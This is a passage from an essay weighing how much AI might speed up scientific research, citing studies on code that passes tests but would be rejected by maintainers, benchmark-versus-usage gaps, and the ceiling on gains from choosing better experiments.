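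Automatic checks also miss problems. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed its tests. Fields that rely on automatic checks may therefore have advanced somewhat less than their scores suggest. Rapid progress on benchmarks may be similarly misleading about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's usage data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than forecasters infer from tests.

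Better judgement about which experiments to run has a limit too, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. About one in ten candidates in drug trials now succeeds, so perfect choices would yield ten times as many treatments. In a field where half of all experiments already work, perfect choices would only double the yield. Larger gains would have to come from asking more ambitious questions, learning more from each result, or running more experiments.

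So AI's record in mathematics makes a large speed-up in every field somewhat more believable, mainly because it shows that AI can have ideas that the best people missed. It doesn't show how often such ideas would work when tested in a laboratory or on patients. The evidence on that is little more than Peltz's five drugs and the early phase 2 trials of AI-discovered molecules, which went about as well as phase 2 trials usually do.
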